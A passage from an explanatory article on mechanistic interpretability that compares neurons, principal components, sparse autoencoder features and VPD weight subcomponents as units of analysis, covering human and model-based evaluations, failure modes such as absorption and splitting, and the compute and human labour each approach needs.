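Researchers can look for better directions in a layer's activations instead of using neurons. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The paper mainly tests AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its first version appeared in 2020, before most research on SAEs.

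The researchers recorded activations on ImageNet photographs, computed the components, and found image patches that matched evenly spaced points along each component or neuron. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance, as much as 2,782 neurons did.

In one study, 22 participants saw a row of patches in the correct order and the same row shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed smoothly from left to right. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer. The researchers also removed components or neurons cumulatively, starting with those that varied most, and in most layers removing components reduced accuracy more than removing neurons.

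The variance comparison was certain to favour components, because no other set of 42 perpendicular directions can account for more variance, so only the size of the gap is informative. The ablation result has a similar weakness, since removing 42 components deletes far more of the layer's variation than removing 42 neurons. The human study is the best evidence, because nothing in the mathematics guarantees that components will be easier to interpret. Still, Dey and colleagues limit their conclusion to networks like AlexNet. Principal components also can't solve superposition, because a layer with two neurons has only two components, and the example above needs three directions.

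### What sparse autoencoders offer

An SAE can have more features than the layer has neurons. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form. For a vector of activations x, the SAE computes its feature activations h and a reconstruction x̂:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the feature activations)

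The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to describe each input with few features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

The three formulas for German, code and recipes have the form of the first equation. To reconstruct the neurons' activations, we multiply each formula's result by its feature's pattern, which is (1, 0) for German, (0, 1) for code and (1, 1) for recipes, and add the products. The German recipe then gives (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 2) instead of (2, 1), so the reconstruction error is (−1, −1). The code with German comments is reconstructed perfectly even though the feature is wrong, so a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an SAE has found the features the network uses.

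The penalty on activity can also produce misleading features. Suppose a network represents any animal by (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for dogs, so a dog is (1, 1). We can compare two possible SAEs, each with feature patterns of length 1:

| Second feature points along | "Animal" on a dog | Second feature on a dog | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both reconstruct the dog perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. Its "animal" feature does not activate on dogs. This fault is called absorption because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. Anyone who used the "animal" feature to find all texts about animals would miss those about dogs.

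Splitting is a different problem, in which a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, such as dogs in news reports and dogs in fiction. The narrow features may be easy to describe, but the network might not distinguish them. In the extreme case, an SAE could memorise the data by having a separate feature for every training text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists both faults among the problems of larger SAEs, along with composition, in which one feature stands for a combination of others. It concludes that training only for sparsity and accurate reconstruction may not produce natural features.

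Evidence on the best SAE size conflicts. The same paper cites earlier work in which wider SAEs had better reconstructions and more interpretable features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAEs for two image models using pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. They checked whether changing the attribute also changed the response of the feature matched to it. Adding features could make this match worse, and moderate sizes gave the best results. The findings may differ because the studies used different measures, since a narrow feature can be easy to describe and still fail to track an attribute reliably.

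### How well people and models understand the units

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues report the largest human comparison, for which they recruited 481 participants to judge units from two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time.

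Half of the units were neurons and half were learned directions. To find a direction, the team took the 300 images that most activated a neuron and used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the whole layer's activations on those images into ten patterns. They kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. This factorisation has the same purpose as an SAE but is a different technique.

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
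|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, contrasting images matched by subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images matched by subject | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Matching the subjects of the images addresses a flaw in the original test. If all the contrasting images show monkeys, a participant can reject a new picture of a monkey without understanding the unit. Colin and colleagues say their correction was only partly successful.

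Participants recognised learned directions more easily than neurons in all three experiments. Directions also became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend. By a gradient-based estimate, the directions were at least as important to the classifiers' decisions as the neurons. However, participants still scored far above chance on neurons, so most of what they needed was visible at the neuron level.

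The choice of unit also affected which network seemed easier to understand. VGG16's and ResNet50's neurons scored about the same, but ResNet50's learned directions scored higher. ResNet50's directions were also spread over more neurons, which suggests more superposition.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier automated study, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They scored units by how similar their most activating images were to each other. In an early layer of a ResNet50, directions found by k-means clustering scored higher than both neurons and the features of a small SAE. So even a simple method can improve on neurons, and an SAE isn't always the best alternative.

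Studies of language models find larger gaps. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new edition of a 2024 Anthropic study, Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions of 100 random SAE features and 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. It then used the descriptions to predict activations on other text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. The researchers also read examples for 50 features and 50 neurons, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

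*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports an interpretability score of about 0.6 for SAE features, roughly four times the score for neurons. But each fact activates more neurons (sometimes 20 or more) than features, and averaging over them lowers the neurons' score. When the researchers compared highly active units one at a time, features scored about 0.7 and neurons less than 0.4, so the advantage of features is probably less than fourfold.

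People can also use descriptions of SAE features to make predictions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 units and judged whether each would be active on a given passage. Their combined answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages. The researchers chose these units from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result shows how well the best descriptions work but is weak evidence about the average feature.

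These scores need some caution. Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many common measures fail simple checks because their scores stay the same after massive changes to the concept labels. The comparisons above also concern what activates a unit, and testing explanations of a unit's effect on the output requires different methods, as the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* points out.

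An SAE may also have an easier task if it has many more features than the layer has neurons, because each feature can then cover a smaller part of the layer's activity. A fair comparison would also measure how much of the network's behaviour a person can predict after reading the same number of neuron or feature descriptions. A set of very clear features could do badly on that test if each one applied to only a few texts.

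### Small circuits can contain unreadable neurons

The main argument for using neurons is Arora and colleagues' finding that neuron circuits can be as small as circuits of SAE features. We might expect neuron circuits to be much larger if features are spread over many neurons.

However, the neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily readable. In the layer with German, code and recipes, neuron 1 is active on German and inactive on code, so it can distinguish the two by itself while neuron 2 stays at its average. A circuit search on that task alone would find only neuron 1, and someone might reasonably label it "German". The label would be wrong for recipes, which never appeared in the test.

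The circuit still helps predict what the network does on that task, but it is less useful for predicting what else would change if we edited the neuron. To find that out, a researcher has to study the neuron on a wide range of text, which takes much more work than finding the circuit.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Braun and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Goodfire, propose a third unit. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), divides a network's weight matrices into simple parts called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction V and writes another direction U:

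output = (V · x) U

For example, let V = (1, 1) and U = (2, 0). The input (3, 1) has a dot product of 4 with V, so the output is 4 × (2, 0) = (8, 0). The input (1, −1) gives zero, so the network doesn't use this subcomponent on that input. In the second weight matrix of an MLP, a neuron's output weights are a special case of a subcomponent in which V selects a single neuron, but V can also combine several neurons.

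The procedure has four main steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, plus a small remainder that makes the sum exact.
2. Train a second network to estimate, at every token, how necessary each subcomponent is, from 0 to 1.
3. Ablate the unnecessary subcomponents by different amounts, and adjust the decomposition so that the output stays the same. Some amounts are random, and an adversarial search chooses others to do as much damage as possible.
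4. Penalise the decomposition for using many subcomponents on one input, or the same subcomponent on many inputs.

Step 3 matters because two subcomponents can cancel each other out, just as two neurons can. A method that only removes everything unnecessary at once could discard both, but VPD has to count both as necessary.

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 subcomponents, about 205 of which were needed for an average token. For comparison, the model has 12,288 MLP neurons, but the subcomponents also cover attention. In the attention layer the researchers examined most closely, most of the subcomponents that determine where the model attends were spread over several heads.

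The original model had a loss of 2.71. With only the necessary subcomponents active, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model reached that range after 8 to 12% of its training, so the decomposition loses a lot of the model's ability. That percentage is close to the one for the GPT-4 SAE, but VPD replaced almost the whole model, while the SAE replaced a single layer. The models also differ enormously in size, so the comparison is rough.

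VPD seems to avoid splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer computes, used more units when more were available. Once the researchers ignored subcomponents of very low importance, a language model rated the rest about as coherent as transcoder units.

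The decomposition is much less reliable when a search targets harmful ablations. The output diverged from the original by 0.83 after 20 steps of search and by 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents matter a great deal. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible search, because the search can exploit random interference between unused parts, but they consider theirs too fragile.

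One of their experiments raises a problem for small circuits of any kind, which is that they can seem to explain a prediction but fail when other parts of the model are partly restored. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Using only six subcomponents raised this to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversarial search partly restored the others. A circuit chosen to withstand such a search had 150 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" fell only to 0.443.

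The six subcomponents can promote "her", but they can't suppress other parts of the model that promote different words. Braun and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research on circuits. Arora and colleagues' tests held the neurons outside a circuit at fixed values, so those tests can't rule out the problem for the 200-neuron circuits.

Braun and colleagues also manually edited a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons, changing its write direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. They compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples had more side effects than the manual edit on text in general, but fewer on nearby tokens. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. They deliberately chose an easy case, and the experiment doesn't show whether editing a neuron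 would have worked as well.

### Compute and human labour

Neurons are the easiest of these units to obtain, because they are already part of the model. A single backward pass can be enough to score them all for one prompt. By contrast, an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B with 32 features per dimension of the residual stream would have 131,072 features and add about 1.07 billion weights. One such SAE for each of the 32 layers would add about 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model has.

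VPD has to train both the subcomponents and the network that estimates their importance, and it has to search repeatedly for harmful ablations. Llama 3.1 8B is about 120 times larger than the model Braun and colleagues decomposed, and they list better compute efficiency among the improvements needed for larger models.

The human labour depends mainly on how many units someone has to read. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, a forerunner of the AlexNet study, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) estimated that interpreting one direction by hand takes about two minutes. Applying that figure to other units gives a rough idea of the work involved:

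| Units | Number | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components for 80% of the variance in one AlexNet layer | 42 | 1.4 hours |
| Neurons for the same share | 2,782 | 93 hours |
| VPD subcomponents in the 67-million-parameter model | 9,972 | 332 hours |
| MLP neurons in the same model | 12,288 | 410 hours |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 459,000 | 15,300 hours |
| Features in the GPT-4 SAE | 16 million | 533,000 hours |

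The estimate comes from early layers of an image classifier, where most units respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours. Polysemantic neurons in a language model would probably take longer.

Checking interpretations with other people adds to the cost. Colin and colleagues tested 160 neurons and 160 learned directions with 481 participants, and paid each $2.75 for about 11 minutes. The total was roughly $1,300 and 88 hours. Klindt and colleagues put the cost of an earlier human study of neurons at $12,000. These costs are a large part of why researchers use language models to write and score descriptions.

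Researchers can also save time by reading only the units in a circuit. At two minutes per unit, reading the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement would take under seven hours, and reading the 150 subcomponents to explain the prediction of one word, "her", would take five hours.
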